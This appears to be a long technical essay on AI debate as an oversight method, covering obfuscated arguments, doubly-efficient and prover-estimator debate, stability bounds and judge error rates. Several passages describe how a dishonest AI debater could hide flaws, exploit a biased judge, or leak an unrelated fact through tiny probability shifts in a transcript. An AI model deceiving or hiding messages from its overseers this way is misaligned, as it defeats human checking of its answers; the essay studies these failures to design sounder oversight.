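An early response, from January 2021, was that the physics results shouldn't be too discouraging, because the questions sometimes confused even people with physics PhDs. Someone who can solve a problem one way may still be unable to assess a different approach, so the debaters lacked the thorough knowledge that debate is meant to draw on. Top physicists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, and the calculation for the logic example supports it, since Bob's chances rise quickly as he gets better at judging the claims along his path. But AI systems would also debate questions at the edge of what they know, and a dishonest debater would have a strong incentive to move the argument there.

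The same response proposed letting debaters make empirical predictions, which could help a great deal. If Bob could test claims in Alice's tree, starting near the top, he could use each result to work out which half contained the mistake, and find it among a million leaves with about 20 experiments. However, the claims in the middle of the argument must have consequences that someone can observe. There is no known experiment that Bob could use to find which half of a range contains a factor of RSA-2048, and the decisive test of a dangerous plan might be to carry it out.

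On this view, it was also too much to ask debate to extract everything a model knows, since that is impossible even with a cooperative person. Detecting catastrophes may require much less, which is a good reason to keep working on debate as a training method. It would be more reassuring if we could tell in advance which questions are safe from obfuscation.

### Writing out the whole argument

Under a different proposal, both debaters write complete arguments before the debate starts, in terms the judge understands. Each reads the other's text and can quote from it. If Alice's argument is false, her text must contain a contradiction or an unsupported statement, which Bob can find by reading every line.

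This works. It defeats Alice's argument about RSA-2048, because she could never list enough intervals to reach single numbers, while Bob can write out his proof in full. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post wrote that debate would probably run much like this in practice.

The drawback is that the debaters have to write down everything. A recursive debate about a million-step argument examines only about 20 claims, but here Alice has to write all million steps and Bob has to check them. Polynomial-time debaters can write only arguments of polynomial length, which is why this approach reaches only MA. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with the resources to write everything out could also skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read both arguments from beginning to end.

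## Doubly-efficient debate: guarantees for debaters with limited computation

If Alice has to write out every step of her argument, Bob can find a mistake with an ordinary amount of work by doing the computation himself and comparing his steps with hers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turn this into a guarantee in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They want the honest debater to need little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge to need only a few human judgments, however long the solution is.

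The paper's example is a contract drafted by a language model. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right, and only people can decide what counts as right. But having lawyers read a whole contract to produce one training example would be far too expensive. With a suitable debate, they would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

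A protocol consists of rules for the judge and an honest strategy for each debater. To settle a class of yes/no questions, it has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation, but the honest one must run in polynomial time. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly.

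When a protocol meets these conditions, the ideal and bounded versions of the game favor the same answer. A limited debater can carry out the honest strategy, which wins more than half the time even against an unlimited opponent. Nobody knows of such a strategy for the debate over which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048.

### Human judgment as a black box

The guarantee should hold for real people, whose reasoning nobody can write down as a formula. The formal model therefore represents human judgment as an oracle that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. The computation under debate, M, is a set of instructions that can include questions to the oracle.

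For example, a researcher might want to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Combining the results is ordinary calculation, but the oracle has to decide whether a flaw is "clear".

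The debaters can also consult the oracle, which for them means predicting what people would say. A language model can do this without asking anyone. The debaters don't have to report their predictions honestly. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, so only those count toward the human effort required. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume that the predictions are accurate, and acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

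In this model, the correct answer is whatever M would output if people answered all of its queries. So the equilibrium answer is the result of a human review that might be too long for anyone to carry out. If people would answer some queries wrongly, the result can be wrong too.

Nobody knows which function human judgment is, so a useful theorem has to hold for every oracle. Complexity theorists say such a theorem "relativizes". *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as claiming that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

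This requirement rules out interactive proofs with a single prover, which would otherwise be a strong competitor to debate. IP is the class of problems that one untrusted prover can settle by answering questions from a randomized polynomial-time judge. IP = PSPACE by a 1992 theorem, so one AI system without an opponent would seem able to settle the same problems as two debaters.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results for 0 (false) and 1 (true), but the judge can also plug in other numbers. With x = 2 and y = 3, "and" gives 6 and "or" gives −1. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the judge tests each claim at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 numbers, so if the judge picks at random from a billion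 numbers, a false claim passes the test with a probability of at most one in ten million.

This stops working when the formula contains a question for a person. A person can answer a question written in 0s and 1s, but there is no fact about what she would say if the third bit were 17, so the prover could make up an answer and the judge would have nothing to check it against. With a randomly chosen oracle, IP = PSPACE is false with probability one.

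The PSPACE theorem for debate still holds with an oracle because its proof does not depend on how the final check is computed, and the judge can perform that check by querying the oracle.

However, some problems involving human judgment don't need two debaters. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for all computations with an oracle. With one prover, the judge has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them being right. But they show that one prover is enough when the output would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. If the computation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs some constant times 100 queries, provided the prover runs in polynomial time. They also have a method for oracles with a simple algebraic form.

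They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't assume equal ability, since an honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computation. The objection about truthfulness is fairer, because a winning honest strategy is useful only if training finds it. Chen and colleagues' method also wouldn't cover the contract, because it is for computations that tolerate errors, and one misplaced comma in the contract matters.

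*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that theorists will have to relax the black-box model to make further progress, because a protocol that can only ask people questions can't use any structure in how they judge.

### Writing out every step

Suppose M takes T steps, its questions to the oracle are l bits long, and people always give the same answer to the same question. The protocol is short:

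1. Alice writes down the result of every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob points to one step he disputes and to the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is true, she can write an accurate record, and she wins because the judge will find that any step Bob points to is correct. If it is false, Bob runs M himself and points to the first step where her record differs from his. Every earlier step is correct, so the judge will see that this one is wrong, and Bob wins.

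Honest debaters need O(T log T) time and the judge needs O(l log T) time. The log T factor comes from writing down positions in the record. The number of human judgments stays at one.

The judge must be able to look up the disputed step without reading the rest, which counts as a form of cross-examination. A second theorem removes this requirement by using the halving debate from the PSPACE proof. If M uses S bits of memory, the judge then runs in O(S log T) time. The original halving debate could cover exponentially many steps, but here T is polynomial, so both debaters can run the computation.

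The researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and leave the plan to Alice. Alice writes a plan and a justification for it, and M becomes the task of checking the justification and carrying out the plan. The same protocol works, with essentially the same bounds. However, the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a good plan and doesn't guarantee that she can find one. The theorem covers the oracle versions of NP and MA, which is the most Barnes and Christiano expected from debate between limited systems.

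People take part only in training. Afterwards the debate still runs, but the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Its reliability depends on whether Bob has learned to find flaws.

### When every step is plausible

People disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed. The oracle can represent this disagreement by answering randomly, as if each query went to a randomly chosen person.

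This breaks the step-by-step protocol, much as random steps broke the halving debate. Suppose there are 100 studies, all so borderline that any rater has an even chance of calling each one flawed. Half of them found that caffeine helps. Alice wants to conclude that it does, so she records "flawed" for the 50 unfavorable studies and "sound" for the 50 favorable ones.

Bob can't win by disputing any one entry, because a random rater could easily have given that answer. The chance of random raters giving all 100 of these answers is about one in 10³⁰, but Bob can't appeal to this figure either, because every other possible record of the 100 answers is just as unlikely. Alice was wrong to choose the outcomes, but no single step shows that she did.

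The protocol for random answers therefore takes the choice away from her. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the result is 1, given the results so far.
2. One copy of Alice and one copy of Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which leaves a number z.
4. If z is at most p, the result is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
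5. Bob can stop the debate and challenge the step.

If Bob challenges, the judge asks many randomly chosen people the question and compares Alice's p with the share who answer 1. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 that a rater would call a certain study flawed. The copies supply 0.83 and 0.45, which add up to 1.28. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.28, which is below 0.75, so the study is recorded as flawed. If the second number had been 0.95, the sum would have been 1.78, leaving 0.78, which is above 0.75, and the study would have been kept.

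If at least one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, z is uniformly random, so one honest debater is enough to guarantee this. Alice can now influence the results only by misstating a probability, and the judge can test a probability by asking enough people. If she states the true probabilities for the 100 borderline studies, about 25 of the unfavorable ones will survive on average.

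### How far small errors can spread

Alice can still bias every probability by an amount too small for anyone to prove. In a computation of T steps, errors of around 1/T each can add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore requires M not to be too sensitive to its oracle.

Let O be the oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| ≤ K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

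where z ranges over all possible questions. If no human answer shifts by more than one percentage point, the output shifts by at most K points.

For example, suppose 1,000 people would all answer "no" to some question. One computation asks a random person and outputs 1 if the answer is "yes". Another asks everyone and outputs 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each person instead had a 0.1% chance of saying "yes", the first computation's chance of outputting 1 would rise from 0 to 0.1%, so its K is 1. The second computation's chance would rise from 0 to 43%, and its K is about 1,000.

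*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses a similar pair of examples and suggests that asking for the second kind of statistic is almost meaningless, because a single error can reverse it. That view is reasonable for a survey but less so for a contract. If 10,000 passages all have to pass and one rater judges each, K is about 10,000.

Repeating each question can fix this. Suppose M collects answers from 1,001 raters on each passage and uses the majority answer, and that for every passage at least nine in ten people would give the same answer. Shifting every probability by 30 percentage points would not change any of the majorities, so K stays below 4 however many passages there are. The debaters have to predict about ten million answers instead of 10,000, but the number of answers the judge needs no longer depends on the length of the contract.

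The two main theorems, both with cross-examination, compare as follows.

| | Fixed human answers | Random human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Human judgments | at most 1 | O(K²) |
| Honest debater wins | always | at least 60% of the time |

The 60% is low partly because M itself only has to be right two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate improves accuracy. If the honest debater wins 60% of debates, the majority result of 101 debates will be right about 98% of the time.

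Every computation of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T. Since the judge needs on the order of K² answers, the debate protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

### Twenty million answers

The printed protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge collect r = 192d² log 100 answers about the disputed step. Alice loses if her stated probability is off by 1/(4d) or more from the share the judge observes. The proof uses natural logarithms, so for K = 1,

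r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

| K | Error at which Alice loses | Human answers for one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percentage points | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 0.08 percentage points | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 0.017 percentage points | 2.0 billion |

These numbers are the same for a computation of a thousand steps and one of a trillion, because the judge examines only one step. The debaters have to be accurate at every step, so the number of samples they draw per step grows slowly with the length of the computation. For K = 1 and a million steps, an honest debater draws about 80 million simulated answers per step.

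The number of human judgments needed to settle a challenge can be too large even though it doesn't grow with T. People could run the whole computation themselves by answering each of its questions once, which takes at most T answers. With the printed constants, a challenge takes fewer human judgments than this full review only if the review would need more than 20 million.

Most of this number is an artefact of the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sharper bound, replaces the 192 with 32 and reduces r to 3.3 million. The factor of 150 is also larger than necessary. If we set d = 20K, the same argument still shows that the honest debater wins at least 55% of the time, and about 59,000 answers are enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked a slightly different version of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The constants in that version differ from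 the printed ones, and they advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants".

The number of people polled will grow with K² in any protocol that tests a single probability by polling, because a more sensitive computation needs a tighter tolerance. If opinion is evenly split, a poll of r people typically misses the true share by 0.5/√r. Just bringing this typical error down to 1/600, the tolerance for K = 1, takes 90,000 people, and halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

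The judge needs these answers only when Bob challenges. A developer could also train a model to imitate the raters, as is common now, but then the guarantee would apply to the model's answers instead of people's.

The tolerance also leaves Alice some freedom even when she defends a true answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who knows some fact unrelated to the verdict. She raises all her stated probabilities slightly if the fact is true and lowers them slightly if it is false. As long as each shift is below 1/(16d), or 0.04 percentage points for K = 1, her chance of winning hardly changes. But the shifts affect the recorded results, so a reader can learn the fact from a long enough transcript.

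Their example is a debater who argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The transcript can therefore be harmful even when the equilibrium answer is correct. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. With a window of 10,000 rounds, he could catch persistent shifts about 100 times smaller than he could with a single-round check, though the judge would have to do more work.

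### Steps a person can check

In all these theorems, T is the number of steps in a version of the computation that people could check. An AI system may reach the same answer in far fewer steps by using judgments that no person can assess, but the honest debater still has to write out the T-step version.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some of what an AI system does can't be broken into human-checkable steps. The thesis holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment is a computation too, so a version of the AI's computation in human-checkable steps should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

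That can still require an impractical amount of work. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and the human-checkable version takes the fourth power of that, Alice has to write down a trillion steps. In the essay's example, a model has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and an argument that people could check might be about as long as the entire training set.

The steps must also together give a reason that people would accept. A person could check every multiplication inside Alice's neural network, and a debate could settle whether she had done them all correctly. But this would only establish what the network outputs, not whether the output is true.

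The same essay extends the model with a second oracle for questions that the debaters can answer but people can't. Each such question expands into a longer series of human-checkable steps. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 AI-checkable steps, each expanding into 1,000 human-checkable ones. Writing everything out would take a million steps, but 2,000 would be enough if she wrote only the short version and then expanded the one step that Bob disputed.

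But if Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob doesn't know which of the 1,000 steps to dispute. He can find out only by expanding them all, which again takes a million steps.

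## Prover-estimator debate: recursion with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) proposes another response to obfuscated arguments. It keeps the recursion but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then has to find a subclaim for which Bob's probability is wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in her argument, she can't find such a subclaim, so lying gains her nothing.

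Brown-Cohen and Irving compare Bob's job to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the person who wrote it probably can't point to one either. This reviewer would lose in the earlier recursive debates, but in prover-estimator debate he only has to say how likely the program is to work.

### The rules

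1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A trusted random draw comes out "yes" with Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets a small starting reward.
3. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. She splits the current claim into q subclaims. A simple rule, fixed in advance, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
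5. Bob takes the subclaims in order and gives each a probability, which may depend on how the earlier ones came out. A random draw with that probability then makes the subclaim true or false.
6. The rule turns these draws into a result of 1 or 0. If Alice said that Bob's probability p was too low, she receives the result minus p, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the result, multiplied by the stake. If she said it was about right, she receives nothing.
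7. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 3 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
8. In the last round, human judgment replaces the draws.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 6 checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with the one he gave for the claim. The stake is multiplied by the same factor every round, so the human judgment at the end counts most.

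### One round on a false claim

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives her claim a probability of 0%. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. She chooses the ranges so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in each.

Bob gives the first subclaim 90%. If it comes out true, he gives the second 8/9. If that also comes out true, he gives the third 7/8, and so on, until he gives the tenth 0% if the first nine are all true. Once a subclaim comes out false, he gives all the later ones 100%. Every draw therefore has exactly one false subclaim, which means that RSA-2048 is composite, as Bob said, so Alice gains nothing in step 6. If Bob had instead given each subclaim an independent 90%, all ten would have come out true 35% of the time, and Alice could have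 profited by saying that his 0% for RSA-2048 being prime was too low.

Alice now has to pick a range. Suppose she picks the first one, and that this is the last round, with a stake of 1.

| Alice says that 90% is | Her gain if the range has no factor | Her gain if it has one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is over many numbers like this one, and nine in ten of them have no factor in the first range. If Bob had said 99%, answering "too high" would have gained her 0.09 on average. Challenging a fair estimate gains her nothing, and she has already lost the starting reward she would have received for answering "composite".

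Alice could still profit if she secretly knew the factor. She would pick the range that contains it, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. Bob has to know roughly as much about the flaw as Alice does, but he doesn't have to find it.

### Stability

The same freedom lets Bob lie about true claims. Suppose the number is prime, and Alice honestly says that all ten ranges are clear. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He is wrong about the main claim by 100 percentage points, but wrong about the first range by only 10. If Alice splits that range into ten, he can be wrong about each part by only one point, and so on. He can divide his error this way because a single false subclaim is enough to make the main claim false.

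The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probability for each subclaim lead to an error of at most ρε in the implied probability for the main claim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a statistical assumption that we would accept if most of the published papers supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and 66 of them support it. Bob would have to get at least 17 of those 66 wrong to overturn the majority. If his probability for each paper is off by one percentage point, he gets 0.66 of them wrong on average, so he can get 17 or more wrong at most 0.66/17 = 3.9% of the time.

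| What the main claim depends on | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Largest effect of a 1-point error on each subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| a majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favor | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9 points |
| a majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favor | 1 | 50 | 50 points |
| all 99 steps of a proof | 1 | 99 | 99 points |

Only the first argument is reasonably stable. When scientists combine studies, they apply a similar standard by dropping one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes.

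This definition comes from the appendix of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The main text uses a stricter one, which requires the error in the main claim to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. But the stricter definition applies only to estimates that stay within ε whatever the earlier draws were, so unlike the appendix's definition, it doesn't cover correlated errors. For example, if Bob says there is a 10% chance that all 99 papers are wrong and a 90% chance that all are right, he is off by 10 points on each paper and also by 10 points on the main claim.

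### The theorem

The theorem covers yes/no questions where both a correct "yes" and a correct "no" have a proof checkable in at most nᶜ steps with the help of human judgment, where n is the length of the question and c is any fixed number. This is roughly the part of NP in which "no" answers also have short proofs, extended with an oracle for human judgment. The proof must also split recursively into subclaims. The stakes are set so that the starting reward is 1/n.

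- Completeness: if Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can expect a payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n, however much computation Bob uses.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error.

An honest Alice earns almost 1/n per question, while one who is right half the time earns at most about half as much. So in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. The theorem states that her share of errors is below 4ε, but the printed proof only establishes 5ε, which for ε = 1% means she is right on at least 95% of questions.

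This result requires the assumptions to hold on nearly every question. Alice may lack a stable argument on at most a fraction ε/(4n) of questions, and may be unable to answer her own subclaims on at most the same fraction. For n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that fraction is one question in 400,000.

Bob's strategy is a circuit that can run Alice's strategy at every gate. The appendix gives a bound on its size proportional to q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η², where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as effort comparable to Alice's, which is true in the sense that the bound doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. But η has to be around ε/n, so the bound grows slightly faster than n³. It therefore guarantees less work than writing out the whole proof only when the proof is longer than that.

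The factor 2³ᑫ is also enormous when an argument relies on many pieces of evidence. It is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. The factor is an upper limit, and a real Bob might need far less.

### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

Suppose Alice's argument is 4-stable, the debate splits a claim twice, and the stake is 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1 in the last. The starting reward is 1/64, and Alice gets exactly that against an honest Bob. If Bob instead gives her true claim a probability of 0%, she loses the starting reward and says that his estimate is too low.

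- If Bob is honest about the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is true. Alice gains 1 × 1/16.
- If he makes the subclaims fit his lie, he must be off by at least 25 points on one of them, and Alice picks it. If he is honest after that, she gains 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
- If he lies again, he must be off by at least 6.25 points on one of the next subclaims. The human judgment catches this at a stake of 1, and Alice gains 1/16.

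Bob loses at least 1/16 to avoid losing 1/64, so he should have been honest. The same cancellation works for any number of rounds if the stake rises by a factor of ρ each time.

But if Alice splits each claim into ten parts that must all be true, Bob only has to be off by one point after two splits. He then loses 0.01 instead of 1/64 (about 0.016), so lying is to his advantage. Raising the stakes tenfold each round would fix this, but the starting reward would shrink to 1/(10N), where N is the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. The debate would then be no more efficient than picking one of those claims at random.

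### How Bob makes estimates that Alice can't beat

For soundness, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. Let g(x) be the true answers to the subclaims that come up for question x, and h(x) Bob's probabilities for every possible combination of answers. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if

|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from g(x) − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from h(x)| < δ

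for every test f that uses Alice's strategy a limited number of times. E is the average over questions. In other words, any pattern that Alice could use to bet against Bob appears about as often in his random draws as in the true answers.

The proof builds these probabilities by repeated correction. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test can distinguish his draws from the true answers, he adjusts his probabilities to remove the test's advantage. For example, suppose Bob estimates a 90% chance that a range contains no factor, but ranges of a certain kind contain one 12% of the time. If Alice says "too high" about those ranges, Bob can run her strategy to see which ranges she would challenge and lower his estimate for them to 88%. The corrections are steps of gradient descent, and standard results show that Bob needs at most a constant times 2²ᑫ/δ²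 of them. Each correction adds a small piece to Bob's circuit.

After that, Alice can expect to gain less than 2δ in each round. Bob's probability for the original question is also indistinguishable from the truth, so her starting reward averages at most P/n + δ. Adding up the rounds gives the bound in the theorem.

Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs the true answer to every subclaim to choose its corrections. It proves that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way. He is also tailored to one Alice, which is why the theorem requires her to commit first.

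### Is stability needed only for usefulness?

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. The soundness half of the theorem doesn't assume stability, so a lying Alice can't profit from an unstable argument. If no stable arguments exist, her average payoff stays low. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using this payoff to tell whether training has succeeded.

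This is correct, but the safety is narrow. If honest arguments are unstable, a good Bob can keep an honest Alice's payoff near zero too, and the game then doesn't favor true answers. In this case, the protocol is safe only if the developers notice the low payoff and don't use her answers.

Alice's high payoff is also reassuring only if Bob plays well. A poorly trained Bob could assign 99% probability to subclaims that are false 10% of the time, and Alice could then earn a high payoff while lying. The theorem is about her payoff against the best Bob available, but the developers see her payoff against the Bob they trained.

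Stability does become a safety matter if developers create it by collecting more evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows how to do this with von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For every question that a person must answer in the proof, the debaters find several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. With enough evidence, the argument becomes stable. But if 66 papers support a claim and all use the same faulty dataset, the vote can look secure and still be wrong. The debate can then reward Alice for a false answer. The paper acknowledges that safety now depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

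### Objections and replies

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the formal work but wrote that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original post. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving agreed with her main point. The announcement leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

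Barnes thinks it is easy to find things that a model has learned but can't defend with a short, stable argument. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is translation learned without supervision. She would prefer a protocol that could detect when the debaters' own understanding would quickly lead them to a flaw, because even a long, unstable argument could then be trustworthy.

Jacob Pfau, who also worked on the safety case for debate, asked whether her concern was instead that Bob's refutations might take too much computation to matter in practice. The factor of 2³ᑫ gives that worry some support. Pfau also suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge wouldn't see the proof, so the debaters would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence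 for that would look like.

The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they share the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving thinks that if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. He accepted that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. The assumption matters a lot because an Alice who knows the factor of RSA-2048 can earn far more by lying than the starting reward is worth.

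Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge with a systematic bias, such as one who finds cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's verdicts inconsistent, and then penalize Bob either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving didn't claim that the protocol prevents this. He separated the question of whether the full human review that a debate stands in for would be safe despite small errors from the question of whether training on debate produces the result of such a review. A systematic bias can make the full review unsafe, whatever the debaters do.

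### No protocol does better with the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that no change to the rules can remove the need for stability as long as the debate treats human judgment as a black box, though it improves the protocol in other ways.

In its protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob gives no probabilities. He first calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the main claim to errors in her answers, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from her answers and the rule for combining them. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and the true majority is against it, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

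After d splits, the chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this bound is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would expose a false answer 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers, and he plays the same way against every Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate only has to do well on average, so it can fail on a particular question. Both protocols cover the same arguments.

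The lower limit applies to Bob and the judge together, even if they can see the entire tree. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, reaching the right answer 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 · ρᵈ human judgments. Bob's predictions of what people would say count toward this total. So for a proof in which every step must hold, Bob and the judge have to check most of the steps. Barnes's objection therefore applies to every protocol that can only ask people questions, not just to prover-estimator debate.

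### What the equilibrium answer now means

A winning answer in the original game has survived every objection that an unlimited opponent could raise. Prover-estimator debate instead gives the answer a probability that has survived only the challenges an opponent of limited ability could make.

Suppose the question is whether the hundredth digit of RSA-2048's smaller factor is even. If Bob says 50%, Alice can't show that he is wrong using ordinary methods. Someone who could factor the number would know the answer, but 50% is still a fair estimate for debaters who can't, just as a 70% chance of rain can be a good forecast even if the day stays dry.

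Like any bounded value, the probability applies to a whole population of questions and can change when the debaters improve. For questions with stable arguments that the debaters can follow, the theorem shows that Alice's answer in equilibrium is almost always the one that a full human review would reach, so the bounded and ideal answers almost always agree. For other questions, the debate can offer at most Bob's probability, which describes what systems like these can work out and may be far from what the judge would conclude after hearing everything.

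## Whether the equilibrium answer is true or only what the judge accepts

A full human review can still reach a false answer, because the people who carry it out can be wrong. The theorems on debate do not account for this possibility. Even *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses what people would say as its standard for a correct answer. Showing that the equilibrium answer is true requires a further argument with four premises.

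1. The value of the game depends only on the judge's verdicts at the end points, meaning the finished debates.
2. Those verdicts are correct.
3. Every true answer has an argument that the judge can check step by step.
4. The debaters can find that argument.

If all four conditions hold, the equilibrium answer is true. The first follows from working backwards, since the verdicts on finished debates determine the winner at every earlier position. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the fourth, but it holds in the ideal game because the debaters have unlimited computation, so only the second and third remain to be established.

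A verdict is "correct" if the judge is right about the last step in front of him, for example that 9 isn't prime. If it meant that he always ruled for whoever gave the true answer at the start, the other premises would be unnecessary. The third premise connects the steps to the answer. There is a tradeoff between these two premises, because a judge who rules only on tiny steps will make fewer mistakes, but fewer truths have an argument made entirely of tiny steps.

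### A judge who is right 98% of the time

Suppose Alice defends a falsehood and has 10 arguments for it. Bob has 10 replies to each argument, exactly one of which is a real refutation. A perfect judge would declare Bob the winner, because he can refute any argument Alice makes.

Now suppose the judge gets each of the 100 possible debates wrong with probability 2%, independently of the others. A particular argument wins for Alice if the judge misses the real refutation and also sees through all nine bad replies. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.67%. Alice needs only one such argument, and under optimal play she knows where it is. Her chance of having one is

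1 − (1 − 0.0167)¹⁰ ≈ 15%.

With 100 arguments it is about 81%. The judge is as reliable as before, but Alice has more places to look for his mistakes.

Alice's chances rise slightly, to 18% and 87%, if our judge's mistakes all favor her, meaning that the judge sometimes misses a real refutation but never accepts a bad reply. In 14 of the 20 settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judges were language models, at least 70% of the errors were endorsements of a wrong answer.

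These figures assume that the judge would make the same mistake every time he read the same debate. Optimal play magnifies errors like these, but not random lapses of attention, because Alice can't predict those. If the judge's errors are random, Bob gives the real refutation, Alice wins 2% of the time, and extra arguments don't help her.

A majority vote helps with stable errors only if the judges don't all share them. Three judges who each err independently in 2% of debates would reach a wrong majority verdict in only 0.12%, which cuts Alice's chances to about 1% with 10 arguments and 11% with 100.

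Longer debates can make the equilibrium answer less likely to be true. One example is a longer tree in which the side that is right has exactly one good move out of 10 on each of its turns, and the error rate for finished debates is still 2%.

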